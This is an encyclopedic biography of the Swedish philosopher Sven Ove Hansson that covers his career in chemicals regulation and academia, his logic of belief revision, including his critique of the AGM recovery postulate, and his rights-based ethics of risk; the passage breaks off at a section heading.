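# Sven Ove Hansson: career and main works of a Swedish philosopher of logic, risk and technology

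## From industrial toxicology to a chair in philosophy

Sven Ove Hansson (born 1951) is a Swedish philosopher who became a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2000. In logic he works on belief revision, the formal study of how a body of beliefs should change when someone adds a belief or gives one up. In ethics he mainly studies what a risk is, how much anyone can know about it, and when it is right to expose other people to it. He has also written for decades on pseudoscience, roughly defined as unreliable teaching that its supporters present as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He was the first chairperson of the Swedish Skeptics association.

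Hansson was in his mid-thirties when he became a full-time graduate student in philosophy, after ten years of paid work for a trade union, a political party and a government commission, ending with a year of popular writing. Much of that work involved toxic substances, which come up again in his philosophy.

### Union, party and chemicals commission

The early dates come almost entirely from his own account. *CV for Sven Ove Hansson* (Hansson, 2016) gives his birthplace as Kävlinge, a small town in the far south of Sweden, and his first degree as a Bachelor of Medicine from Lund University in 1972. In Sweden that degree marked the end of the preclinical part of medical training and did not make him a physician. He lists no later medical qualification.

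From 1975 to 1978, Hansson was an official of the Swedish Factory Workers' Union, responsible for industrial medicine and toxicology. In 1976, while he was still in his twenties, the government also appointed him to the Products Control Board, the authority that then dealt with hazardous products. He served on the board until 1982. From 1978 to 1983 he worked at the headquarters of the Swedish Social Democrats. While working there, he began to study philosophy in his spare time, and he earned a Bachelor of Arts from Uppsala University in 1981.

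In 1983 Hansson took the largest of his early posts, as secretary general of *kemikommissionen* (the chemicals commission), a government committee set the task of reforming how Sweden controlled and regulated hazardous chemicals. He names two major outcomes, new legislation and a new government agency, the National Chemicals Inspectorate. The Inspectorate succeeded the Products Control Board, on whose board he had served for six years before he worked on the reform.

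The commission work ended in 1985. Hansson then worked for a year as a full-time popular science writer, and in 1986 he enrolled as a full-time graduate student in theoretical philosophy at Uppsala.

An article from his second year there shows the influence of his earlier work as a union toxicologist. In the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, Hansson (1987) asked what people are doing when they compare two risks and call one more serious. He pointed out that people may disagree because they weigh deaths, various diseases and environmental damage differently. His example was pesticides. A decision-maker can try first to get rid of the products that harm animals and nature, or first to protect the people who handle the products at work. Hansson noted that environmental groups and the farm workers' union had set different priorities.

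### Two doctorates

Swedish universities teach theoretical philosophy (logic, knowledge and science) and practical philosophy (ethics, value and political philosophy) as separate subjects. Philosophers ordinarily earn a doctorate in one of them, but Hansson earned one in each. He received the first, in theoretical philosophy, at Uppsala in 1991 for *Belief Base Dynamics*, on how to change the limited set of beliefs from which a person's other beliefs follow. He received the second, in practical philosophy, at Lund in 1999 for *Structures of Value*.

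The change of subject was probably smaller than the two names suggest, because much of his work on value is also formal. In the 2018 chapter "Formal Investigations of Value", for example, Hansson distinguishes three ways of expressing a value, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work. A speaker can classify a thing ("good", "best"), compare it with another ("better", "equal in value") or put a number on it. Hansson examines which of these kinds of expression can define the others.

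"Money-Pumps" uses a logician's methods to examine an old thought experiment in practical philosophy about a person whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she holds A, she will pay a little to exchange it for B, then a little more to exchange B for C, and more again to exchange C for A. She then has A again, but less money. Philosophers have used the story to argue that such preferences are irrational, because anyone who has them can be exploited.

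Between the two degrees, Hansson held posts and titles that do not translate well. Swedish universities give the title of *docent*, which carries no salary of its own, to people they recognise as qualified independent researchers and teachers, at a level above the doctorate. Hansson compares it to the Habilitation, the second qualification that German universities traditionally expected of a future professor. He became docent twice, in theoretical philosophy at Uppsala in 1992 and in practical philosophy at Lund in 1999.

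From 1993 to 1999 he was *forskarassistent* (literally "research assistant") at Uppsala, a post that gave people with a doctorate some years mainly for research. Hansson translates the title as "associate professor", but "assistant professor" is probably closer in rank.

Hansson (1992) set out an early view of philosophical work in *Det filosofiska hantverket* ("The craft of philosophy"), taking up Immanuel Kant's warning against the idea that a philosopher can gain insight by listening to an inner oracle. Kant held that serious philosophy is prosaic work, and Plato had described it as a craft in several dialogues. Hansson thought the warning as timely as ever, and wrote that spreading mists of thought is often a safer method than dispersing them for a philosopher who wants public success.

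### The chair at KTH

Hansson moved to KTH in 1999 on a research position and became professor of philosophy there in 2000. He headed the Division of Philosophy from 2000 to 2015 and the larger Department of Philosophy and History from 2005 to 2010 and again in 2014–2015. Both headships had ended by January 2016, the date of his CV, though some short biographies still describe him as head of the department.

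His books from these years move back and forth between his fields. Hansson (2016), in *List of Publications in English*, has four under his name alone, apart from a volume of solutions to exercises:

- *Setting the Limit* (1998), on occupational health standards and what science can and cannot settle about them
- *A Textbook of Belief Dynamics* (1999), on the logic of changing beliefs
- *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001)
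- *The Ethics of Risk* (2013)

The first of these returned to the subject of his union job twenty years after he had left the job. He has written many more papers. In January 2016 he counted well over 300 publications in international refereed journals, and Aalto University's *Sven Ove Hansson*, a speaker's biography for a 2020 conference, gave a total of well over 350 papers in refereed journals and books.

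Twenty-five people had completed doctorates under Hansson's supervision by January 2016, according to his own list. Twenty of the doctorates were in philosophy. The other five went to Mikael Johannesson in systems ecology (1998), Eduardo Fermé in computer science (1999), Christina Rudén in toxicology (2002), and Anna-Karin Lindberg (2010) and Qian Ding (2013) in risk and safety. Three of the twenty-five had finished before Hansson held a chair. He had also supervised twenty-six students for the licentiate, a shorter Swedish research degree that many students take on the way to a doctorate, and seventeen of them had gone on to complete a doctorate with him.

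Some of them became his collaborators. Fermé and Hansson wrote *Belief Change: Introduction and Overview* (2018), a survey of the logic of belief revision. Niklas Möller, who took his doctorate in philosophy in 2009, was one of Hansson's co-editors on the *Handbook of Safety Principles* (2018). The mixture of subjects is partly due to the university, since a philosopher at a technical university has engineers and natural scientists for colleagues. But few philosophers could have supervised a thesis in toxicology, and Hansson's years at the union and on the chemicals commission are the obvious reason he could.

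### Government boards and honours

Hansson continued to hold public appointments after he became an academic. He sat on the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel from 1981 to 1992, through his last years in party politics, the chemicals commission and all of his first doctorate. He joined the board of the Natural Science Foundation (1989–1992) while still a graduate student. From 2000 to 2005 he was one of the researchers on the Government Research Advisory Board. He also lists four temporary government commissions, three on environmental policy and one on social insurance.

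At the time of the CV, he sat on Stockholm's regional board for ethical review and was a deputy on the national advisory board for gene technology. He was vice chairperson of *Riskkollegiet*, a Swedish association for risk research, from 2001 to 2003. In 2023, three decades after he left the nuclear fuel board, he published the paper "Nuclear waste as a socio-technical problem".

His honours have come mostly from the technical side of his work. He has been a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences since 2009. He joined the board of the international Society for Philosophy and Technology in 2007 and was its president from 2011 to 2013. His CV lists no prizes or honorary doctorates, and the only honours in the biography from Aalto University are the academy membership and the presidency.

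### Editor of *Theoria*

Hansson has edited *Theoria* since September 1999. Founded in 1935, it is by Hansson's description the only international, refereed philosophy journal published in Sweden. For its 75th anniversary, in October 2010, he and seven other editors-in-chief met near Stockholm to discuss philosophy publishing. The journal later printed the discussion as *A theoria round table on philosophy publishing* (Bengt Hansson, van Ditmarsch and colleagues). Bengt Hansson, who had edited *Theoria* until 1994, chaired it. KTH's *Theoria* (2026), a notice from April of that year, lists Sven Ove Hansson and Henrik Lundvall as editors of the journal, which comes out every two months.

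In February 2013 he also became editor of the book series *Outstanding Contributions to Logic*. His homepage lists a second series, *Philosophy, Technology and Society*, and seats on the editorial boards of *Synthese*, *Studia Logica* and the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, among others.

As editor he has often written about how philosophers should behave. His pieces for *Theoria* include "Ten Commandments for Journal Referees" (2013), "The Ethics of Doing Philosophy" (2015) and "Anonymous Philosophical Communication" (2018). He has returned most often to plagiarism, on which he wrote a first editorial, "Philosophical plagiarism" (2008), and a longer one, "Philosophical Plagiarism under the Spotlight" (2019).

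The next issue carried a 28-page article by Michael V. Dougherty, a philosopher at Ohio Dominican University who specialises in exposing such cases. Dougherty (2019), in *The Corruption of Philosophical Communication by Translation Plagiarism*, examined a form of plagiarism that readers seldom notice, in which someone republishes another author's work in a different language and claims authorship. He devoted much of the article to the difficulty of proving this. He also discussed the harm to researchers who cite the plagiarised article in good faith. He concluded that philosophers have to discuss such articles openly if the published literature is to stay reliable.

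Not everyone in the profession has wanted that. In a later article on philosophy and theology, Dougherty put a misplaced wish to protect personal and institutional reputations first among the obstacles to reform. As editor, Hansson has favoured openness. Two issues after Dougherty's article in *Theoria*, he published a one-page notice, "Further developments after Professor Dougherty's recent article in *Theoria*" (2019), and he closed the year with an editorial, "Cheating Students". The nine-page "Disguised Plagiarism", which cites Dougherty's article, followed in 2020. Another editorial is titled "How not to deal with plagiarism". The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported that *Theoria* had published a recap and assessment of two related plagiarism scandals at the French National Centre for Scientific Research.

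It is harder to tell how far this has reached. PhilArchive lists ten works that cite the 2008 editorial, six by Hansson and three by Dougherty. Citation counts are a poor measure of whether editors have changed their practice, but these suggest that the written discussion has been mostly between the two of them.

### Retirement, and work since

KTH marked his retirement with a workshop in Stockholm on 13 and 14 December 2019. The programme, *Philosophical Tools for Real-World Problems*, was subtitled "Reflections on Sven Ove Hansson's Style of Philosophizing", and the speakers came from most of the fields he had worked in. Fermé talked about belief revision and Sabine Roeser of TU Delft about the ethics of risk. Linda Schenk of the Karolinska Institute, Stockholm's medical university, discussed occupational exposure limits, the legal limits on how much of a substance workers may breathe in.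 Maarten Boudry of Ghent spoke on diagnosing pseudoscience, and Wlodek Rabinowicz, Hansson's predecessor as editor, on "Sven Ove's *Theoria*". Hansson gave the last talk, "A future for philosophy?".

A year later he had a project at Uppsala University, where he had earned his first doctorate. In December 2020 its philosophy department announced, in *Sven Ove Hansson places project at the department*, that it would host his research on combining probabilities with all-or-nothing beliefs, funded by the Swedish Research Council. The notice lists him as a professor at KTH, so his link to Uppsala is the research grant, and there is no sign that he holds a second chair there.

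Hansson's work remains associated with KTH, whose *Recent publications from the Division of Philosophy* has entries for him in every year from 2022 to 2025. They include chapters on risk and the precautionary principle, and historical papers on John Stuart Mill and on Nicolas de Condorcet as a forerunner of John Rawls. They also include a two-page item published in *Think* in 2025, "A Proof That This Article Has Not Been Published in *Think*".

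Hansson has also returned to medicine. His 2021 paper in *BMC Medical Ethics* (abstract on PhilPeople) examined the ethics of explantation, the removal of medical devices from patients' bodies. Surgeons remove implants because the device is defective, its battery has run down, a better model exists, the patient has recovered, or the patient asks. Each clinical discipline had been discussing its own cases, and he brought these discussions together. In 2025 he published on pseudoscience in *Philosophy of Science*, and a piece called "The Demolition of American Science" in *Theoria*.

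## How beliefs should change: his work in logic

Someone who finds that one of her beliefs is false usually has to give up others as well. If she believes that every swan in the park is white and that the bird by the pond is one of those swans, her beliefs imply that the bird is white. When it turns out to be black, she has to give up at least one of the two beliefs, but logic does not determine which. Belief revision, the study of such choices, became a separate subject in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists working on updating databases and philosophers working on rational belief turned out to have much the same problem. Hansson wrote a standard reference article on it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), and last revised it on 29 July 2026.

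### The AGM model

Most work in the field starts from a model that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logical consequence, meaning that whatever follows from sentences in K is also in K. No person believes every consequence of her beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as everything she is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

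The model has three kinds of change. Expansion (K+p) adds a sentence p and whatever then follows. Contraction (K÷p) gives up p. Revision keeps the set consistent by giving up the negation of p (¬p) before adding p.

The hard one is contraction. Deleting p is not enough, because other sentences in K may imply it. The AGM method, partial meet contraction, has three steps:

1. Find the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Each is so large that putting back any other sentence from K would make p follow again. Logicians call these subsets remainders.
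2. Select the best remainders, the ones most worth keeping.
3. Keep only the sentences that all the selected remainders have in common.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a closed set works in this way if and only if it satisfies six postulates. Most are fairly uncontroversial, such as the requirement that giving up a belief one never had changes nothing. The recovery postulate has been disputed, and Hansson's objections to it are closely tied to his own way of representing beliefs.

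### Belief bases

In a closed set, a trivial consequence has the same standing as the belief it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. Her belief set then also contains "Either Shakespeare or Charles Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". If she stops believing that Shakespeare wrote it, she has no reason to keep that sentence and start suspecting that Dickens did.

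In his 1991 dissertation, Hansson worked instead with belief bases, which contain only the sentences a person believes independently of their other beliefs. Changes apply to the base, and a derived belief disappears once nothing in the base supports it.

Two people can have the same beliefs on different bases. Let p be "The Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q "Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Abe's base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p↔q}, where p↔q means that p and q are both true or both false. The same sentences follow from both bases. But if both men give up p, Abe is left with {q} and Bob with {p↔q}. Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob no longer has a view on it. If they then learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Bob concludes that Ms. Smith will not vote for it, and Abe still thinks she will.

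AGM can reproduce this case by giving Abe and Bob the same belief set but different rules for selecting remainders, as Hansson himself points out in the encyclopedia. With bases, the explanation lies in what each man believes independently, whereas AGM needs a separate selection rule for each.

Bases have a clearer advantage when someone's beliefs are inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent closed set is the set of all sentences. A person who contradicts herself about train times ends up with the same belief set as one who contradicts himself about Cleopatra, and neither can recover from it. Their bases still differ, and each person can restore consistency by dropping some of the less important sentences from the base. Hansson introduced this repair, which he called consolidation, in the dissertation. Bases also help with repeated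 changes. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, called this their most important attraction, since nobody had yet given a satisfactory account of such changes for closed sets.

### Recovery and the Cleopatra example

According to the recovery postulate, a person who gives up p and then adds it back regains all her old beliefs. In symbols, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p. The idea is that someone who gives up a belief should lose as few others as possible. In some cases the postulate looks right. Someone who thinks she has lost the dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with.

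Hansson's best-known counterexample to the recovery postulate is about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should believe this, but recovery implies that she also goes back to believing in a son and a daughter, which she has no reason to do.

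A conditional causes the problem. While the reader believed the book, her belief set contained the sentence "If Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter", because she believed the second half. Fermé (1998) pointed out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* that this sentence has to remain after the contraction.

The proof uses c for "Cleopatra had a child" and c→d for the conditional. If some remainder lacked c→d, adding c→d to it would make c follow, because remainders are as large as they can be without implying c. In classical logic ¬c implies c→d, so adding ¬c would make c follow too. But a set that yields c even when ¬c is added already implies c, and by definition no remainder does. Every remainder therefore contains the conditional, and so does the intersection of the selected remainders. When the reader then learns that Cleopatra did have a child, the conditional restores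 the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

In another of Hansson's examples, recovery has a worse result. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that George is a criminal, so they also stop believing that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires them to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

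An obvious remedy is to replace recovery with a milder condition. In *Belief contraction without recovery*, Hansson (1991) tried core-retainment, under which a person may lose a belief only if it plays some part in making p follow from K. He proved that for closed sets, core-retainment and four of the other postulates together imply recovery, even though core-retainment seems much weaker than recovery and hard to object to. The conditional again causes the problem. By the reasoning above, c→d never helps any set to imply c, so core-retainment requires keeping it when c is given up.

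Hansson concluded that reasonable contraction without recovery does not seem possible for closed sets but is possible for bases. The reader's base consists of "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". Each sentence implies that Cleopatra had a child, so the reader must remove both to give up that belief. When she later adds "Cleopatra had a child", it is the only sentence in her base.

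Other logicians have since built contractions on closed sets that do not satisfy recovery. Fermé's version removes an offending conditional along with p and satisfies the other five postulates, so by Hansson's theorem it must violate core-retainment. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied another, severe withdrawal, which Hansson considers the most plausible of these attempts. A scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but in severe withdrawal at least one of them cannot be given up without the other. The 2026 text of the encyclopedia entry still describes finding a plausible contraction on closed sets without recovery as an open problem.

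### Makinson's defence and Hansson's answer

Makinson, one of the three founders, thought the counterexamples had less force than they seemed to. He explains in *David Makinson*, his annotated list of publications, that his 1997 paper on them distinguished "naked" from "clothed" theories. A naked theory is just a closed set of sentences, while a clothed theory also has a structure of reasons. In the Cleopatra story, the reader's memory of where her own beliefs came from provides that structure. Makinson accepted that recovery fails for clothed theories but held that it remains appropriate for naked ones.

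In *Recovery Recovered* (2000), Stephen Murray Glaister defended recovery differently, arguing that people seldom name everything they are giving up. The reader says that she no longer believes Cleopatra had a child, but the context makes it clear that she means to drop more than that one sentence. If the contraction removes everything she means to drop, the conflict with recovery disappears. In a review of the paper, Makinson suggested that the two defences might have common ground, since the context may show that she means to drop whatever depended on the belief.

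A further defence depends on who provides the information. In *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer considered a version in which someone tells the reader that Cleopatra had no children. If the same person later takes this back, the reader's reason for dropping her old beliefs is gone and she should regain them. She need not do so if the correction comes from somebody else.

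Hansson answered Makinson and Glaister in *Recovery and epistemic residue* (1999), which appeared shortly before Glaister's article. He accepted recovery as a by-product of a model that simplifies for the sake of clarity, but not as a requirement on perfectly rational people. He expected rejected beliefs to leave some remnants, but saw no reason why these should always be enough to restore everything. In his review of the paper, Makinson described the model's simplification as idealisation in the sense of "a useful over-simplification".

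By this point the two men disagreed about little. Both thought that recovery fails once beliefs come with reasons attached, and a belief base is a simple way of attaching them. They still disagreed about whether a "naked" closed set, one without reasons attached, describes any believer worth modelling. A later paper, *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition*, rejected recovery even for naked sets, on the ground that a smaller closed set can have as much informational value as a larger one that contains it.

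Erik J. Olsson, who had worked with Hansson on comparing AGM with Levi's theory, defended AGM against Neil Tennant in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*. In his view, Tennant's counterexamples worked only for belief bases, where everyone already knew that recovery fails. But he also thought that AGM, though logically impeccable, was too far from the way people really change their minds.

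The dispute matters less for revision than for contraction. When a person revises by p, she first gives up ¬p, and recovery requires her to keep conditionals of the form "if ¬p, then r". These all follow from p anyway, so they make no difference once she adds p. The dispute may matter more for repeated revision, since Chopra and colleagues report that John Cantwell constructed examples like Hansson's for a series of revisions.

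### Kernel contraction

The AGM method, partial meet contraction, also works on bases, but in 1994 Hansson published a more general method called kernel contraction. Partial meet contraction uses the largest subsets of the base that do not imply the unwanted sentence, while kernel contraction uses the smallest subsets that do imply it, called kernels, and removes at least one sentence from each.

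A person might have the belief base {p, p∨q, p→q} and want to give up q. Here p means "Anna is in the office", q means "Ben is in the office", p∨q means "At least one of them is there", and p→q means "If Anna is there, so is Ben".

1. She finds the kernels, the subsets that imply q but would stop implying it if they lost any member. There are two, {p, p→q} and {p∨q, p→q}.
2. She cuts at least one sentence from each kernel. Suppose she cuts p from {p, p→q} and p→q from {p∨q, p→q}.
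3. She keeps the rest of the base, which is {p∨q}.

Partial meet contraction cannot give this result. The maximal subsets of the base that do not imply q are {p, p∨q} and {p→q}. Selecting one of them gives that set, and selecting both gives the empty set because they share no elements.

A person who ends up with {p∨q} has given up p without needing to, because p no longer leads to q once p→q has gone. Whether that is a fault depends on why she believed p and p→q. If a caretaker told her both, and she now learns that he was talking about a different day, she should drop both. She still has good reason to believe p∨q, because she saw a light in the office. Kernel contraction permits her to drop both, but it would also permit this if she had no such reason.

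Every partial meet contraction is a kernel contraction, but not the reverse. Hansson also showed in *Kernel contraction* that kernel contraction is better suited to repeated changes. Logicians are still extending both methods. *Generalized Partial Meet and Kernel Contractions* (Garapa and Reis, 2024) defines two wider classes of operation that contain the old ones.

### Refusing new information, and descriptor revision

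In AGM revision, the person always ends up believing the new input. Hansson's article "What's New Isn't Always Best" introduced a 1997 issue of *Theoria* on models without this rule. His own proposal, semi-revision, adds the new sentence to the belief base and then consolidates the base, removing sentences to make it consistent. If the old beliefs are worth more, the new sentence is removed. He also studied shielded contraction with Fermé, in which some beliefs are immune and an attempt to give them up changes nothing.

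Descriptor revision, which he set out in a 2014 article and a 2017 book, is a larger departure. Hansson begins by describing the result the person wants. He writes 𝔅p for "p is believed". Revision by p is then a change that makes 𝔅p true, and contraction by p is one that makes ¬𝔅p true. The same notation covers changes for which AGM has no operation. For example, making up one's mind about p is a change that makes 𝔅p ∨ 𝔅¬p true.

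The person chooses directly among the belief sets that she could end up with, taking the closest one that fits the description. Hansson argues that this is more realistic than choosing among remainders, because in a language with infinitely many sentences, remainders are infinite objects that nobody could survey. Recovery does not hold in the new framework, because the chosen belief set need not contain the awkward conditionals. But the result depends heavily on which belief sets are available to choose from, and the theory takes these as given.

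The abstract of the 2014 article on PhilArchive describes previously studied operations as special cases of descriptor revision. Hansson later qualified this claim in *AGM contraction is not reconstructible as a descriptor operation* (2017), an article that KTH announced.

### Full beliefs and probabilities

None of these models represents degrees of confidence. Probability theory does, but it has trouble with beliefs that people take for granted. If full belief means probability 1, nobody can give up a full belief, because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, never lowers a probability of 1.

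Setting the limit a little lower, say at 0.95, creates a different problem. Two sentences may each have probability 0.96 while the probability that both are true is only 0.94. The person then fully believes each sentence but not their conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb's more complex criterion avoids this, but under it a sentence with probability 0.51 can count as a full belief.

Hansson published his solution in 2020 and developed it further in 2023. It uses infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. A full belief has a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less than 1. If two full beliefs each leave an infinitesimal doubt, the combined doubt is still infinitesimal, so the conjunction of the two beliefs is also a full belief. His later project at Uppsala addressed the same problem.

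Suppose someone takes it for granted that the library is open. She gives an infinitesimal probability ε to it being closed for a holiday, and the far smaller ε² to it being closed because of a fire. When she learns that it is closed, she moves almost all the probability to these two cases and keeps the ratio between them. A holiday was infinitely more likely than a fire, so she now fully believes that it is a holiday. She leaves an infinitesimal probability on the library being open, so she can still return to believing that it is.

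Hansson compares such a probability function to an iceberg, with the full beliefs as its tip. In the 2023 article he proved that, for consistent inputs, the changes in the full beliefs are exactly the AGM revisions. Hansson, the best-known critic of AGM contraction, thereby gave AGM revision a foundation in probability.

### What is still open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats AGM and the theories developed from it as the core of the field, but also lists several things they do not yet do well. Many logicians have proposed rules for repeated revision, but they disagree widely about which are adequate.

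Conditional beliefs are a harder case because giving up one belief can add another, which contraction in the AGM sense never does. If a hotel guest stops believing that the man in the next room is deaf, he gains a new belief: if he practises the trumpet at night, he will wake the man up. In a 2019 article, described in KTH's *Impossibility Results for Belief Contraction* (2020), Hansson showed that three conditions on contraction that look weak and plausible cannot all hold together.

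### Preference and obligation

The AGM model came partly from Alchourrón and Makinson's attempts to describe changes in legal codes, and Hansson has worked on the logic of norms for as long as he has worked on belief. *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001) brings together his logic of preference, which covers judgements that one thing is better than another, and his deontic logic, which covers obligation and permission. He had linked the two in "Preference-based deontic logic" (1990). In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. This has the strange result that someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it. Hansson makes obligations depend on how bad it would be to fail in them. If p is obligatory, and failing to do q would be at least as bad as failing to do p, then q is obligatory too. Someone who neither posts nor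 burns the letter leaves it on the desk, where it can still be posted. That is a smaller failing than not posting it at all, so the duty to post it doesn't create a duty to post it or burn it. Hansson also wrote with Makinson, his opponent over recovery, on how to apply a set of rules as fully as possible when applying all of them would lead to a contradiction.

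## When is it right to expose others to risk?

Moral philosophers have mostly discussed actions with known results, and Hansson thinks that their theories fail when applied to actions that merely risk harm. For example, someone who drives to a postbox creates a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and she learns only afterwards whether she has hit anyone. Hansson argued this in "Ethical criteria of risk acceptance" (2003) and at book length in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He had already met the problem in his government work on chemicals and nuclear waste.

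Risk analysts had their own answer. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) traces their field to the late 1960s, when the public was growing worried about new technologies. Risk analysts usually define a risk as an expected value, the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people is then a risk of 0.05 deaths. In everyday speech, "risk" just means that something bad may happen. Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007, revised 2022), credits a 1975 study of reactor safety with bringing the expected-value definition into the field.

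### Why the usual theories fail

In the usual division of labour, moral philosophers work out how good or bad each outcome is, and decision theorists combine those values with probabilities. Hansson thinks this leaves out too much. Throwing a brick at someone from a high building differs morally from throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below, a difference that is hard to express in probabilities. Hansson argues that including the thrower's intentions in the description of the outcomes would still miss what is wrong with taking the risk, because that wrong is not a feature of any particular outcome.

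Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so they have to decide which consequences count when the outcome is uncertain. They could count only what actually happens. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) tests this rule with the example of an engineer who lets a heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. By this rule, she acted rightly if the bridge holds. Few people would agree, and the rule could not have helped her decide beforehand.

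Most utilitarians maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Hansson accepts this approach when it is applied to many cases. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the law will save about 100 people a year. But suppose someone has to choose once between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody can know which choice will kill fewer people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the average in an isolated case.

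Hansson concedes that few decisions are isolated. An authority that applies the rule to every decision about car safety should end up with fewer deaths. Averaging over many decisions does not work for a nuclear war, because there would be no later decisions to make up for it.

His other objection is about fairness. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a utilitarian would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. That is hard to accept when refusing adds about nine expected deaths. The encyclopedia entry has a more persuasive version, in which the alternative is a 1 in 100 risk for each of 100 people. The difference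 is only 0.1 expected deaths, and many people would accept that increase to avoid almost certainly killing one person.

Theories based on rights protect the repairman but have trouble with small risks. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether someone violates a person's rights by imposing even a slight probability of a harm that would violate them. If so, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Nozick pointed out that a tradition that forbids stealing even a penny has no basis for choosing a probability below which risks are allowed. Hansson finds the same difficulty in theories based on duties.

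In contract theories, whether it is right to expose people to a risk depends on their consent. If everyone's actual consent is required, any resident can veto any car or coal stove. Philosophers therefore imagine what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being. Hansson concludes that this thought experiment does not settle which risks are acceptable, because the answer depends on the rule for handling uncertainty that the imagined people are assumed to follow.

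### A right with exceptions

Hansson starts from the person who bears the risk. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm to their health or property. "Prima facie" means that the right holds unless something overrides it. He calls the question of what can override it the exemption problem.

He reaches his answer by trying out rules and repairing them:

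1. A risk is acceptable if someone gains more from it than it costs. This permits anyone to endanger one person for another's profit.
2. The person at risk must herself gain more than she loses. This would stop nearly all traffic, because she gains nothing from most of the strangers who drive past her.
3. People may also share a risk that benefits each of them. Drivers can now endanger one another, since each of them is allowed to drive.
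4. People may exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while a distant factory makes something she does use and endangers people who may in turn use the first factory's product.
5. The whole arrangement must also be fair.

He added the last condition to rule out a society with two classes. The upper class is safe, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule permits this society because everyone in it gains something.

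In Hansson's final version, others may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" and she benefits from that system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. He also insists that an overridden right does not disappear, so someone who imposes an acceptable risk may still owe something to the people who bear it.

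### A plant and its neighbours

A hypothetical example shows how much this differs from cost-benefit analysis. A chemical plant adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death of each of its 1,000 neighbours. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one a century. If the analyst values a life at $10 million, the risk costs $100,000 a year. The owner gains $150,000 a year, so by cost-benefit analysis the plant should run.

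Each neighbour bears $100 of that cost. If the owner keeps the whole gain, he is the only one who doesn't lose. If he instead pays each neighbour $120 a year, he still has $30,000 left, and by the analyst's own figures everyone is better off. The payments only move money from one person to another, so a cost-benefit analyst who looks only at the total will give the same verdict with or without them.

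In Hansson's view, the payments could be decisive, but not on their own. It also matters whether the neighbours benefit from plants that endanger other people, and whether the dangerous plants all stand in the poorest districts. The neighbours may gain enough from industry as a whole to make the plant acceptable without any payment. But if the authorities always choose the same district because its residents cannot afford lawyers, the arrangement may be inequitable even with the $120.

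Defenders of cost-benefit analysis usually reply that the winners could compensate the losers, and that governments can correct unfairness more cheaply through taxes than by blocking useful projects. They add that most people come out ahead over many projects. This is a serious argument, and it resembles Hansson's fourth rule in that both consider a whole system of risks. But the gains even out only if different people lose each time, and nothing in the calculation ensures that. Hansson writes that the standard approach requires justifying the risk as such, whereas his own requires justifying exposing "Ms. Smith" to it.

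The word "equitable" is a weaker point in his proposal. Two officials could both accept the criterion and still disagree about the plant, because one counts the whole national economy as the system and the other only the local chemical industry. They could also disagree about what to compare the neighbours' lives with when judging whether the system is to their advantage. Hansson called the criterion preliminary in 2004 and said it needed to be specified in several respects. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, saying that attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights remain "philosophical sketches".

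The criterion also does not help an official who is unsure whether to start from rights at all, which Van de Poel (2025) describes as moral uncertainty. A government may not know whether to seek the greatest good for the greatest number or to respect individual rights, or how to weigh the two.

### Harm that nobody can detect

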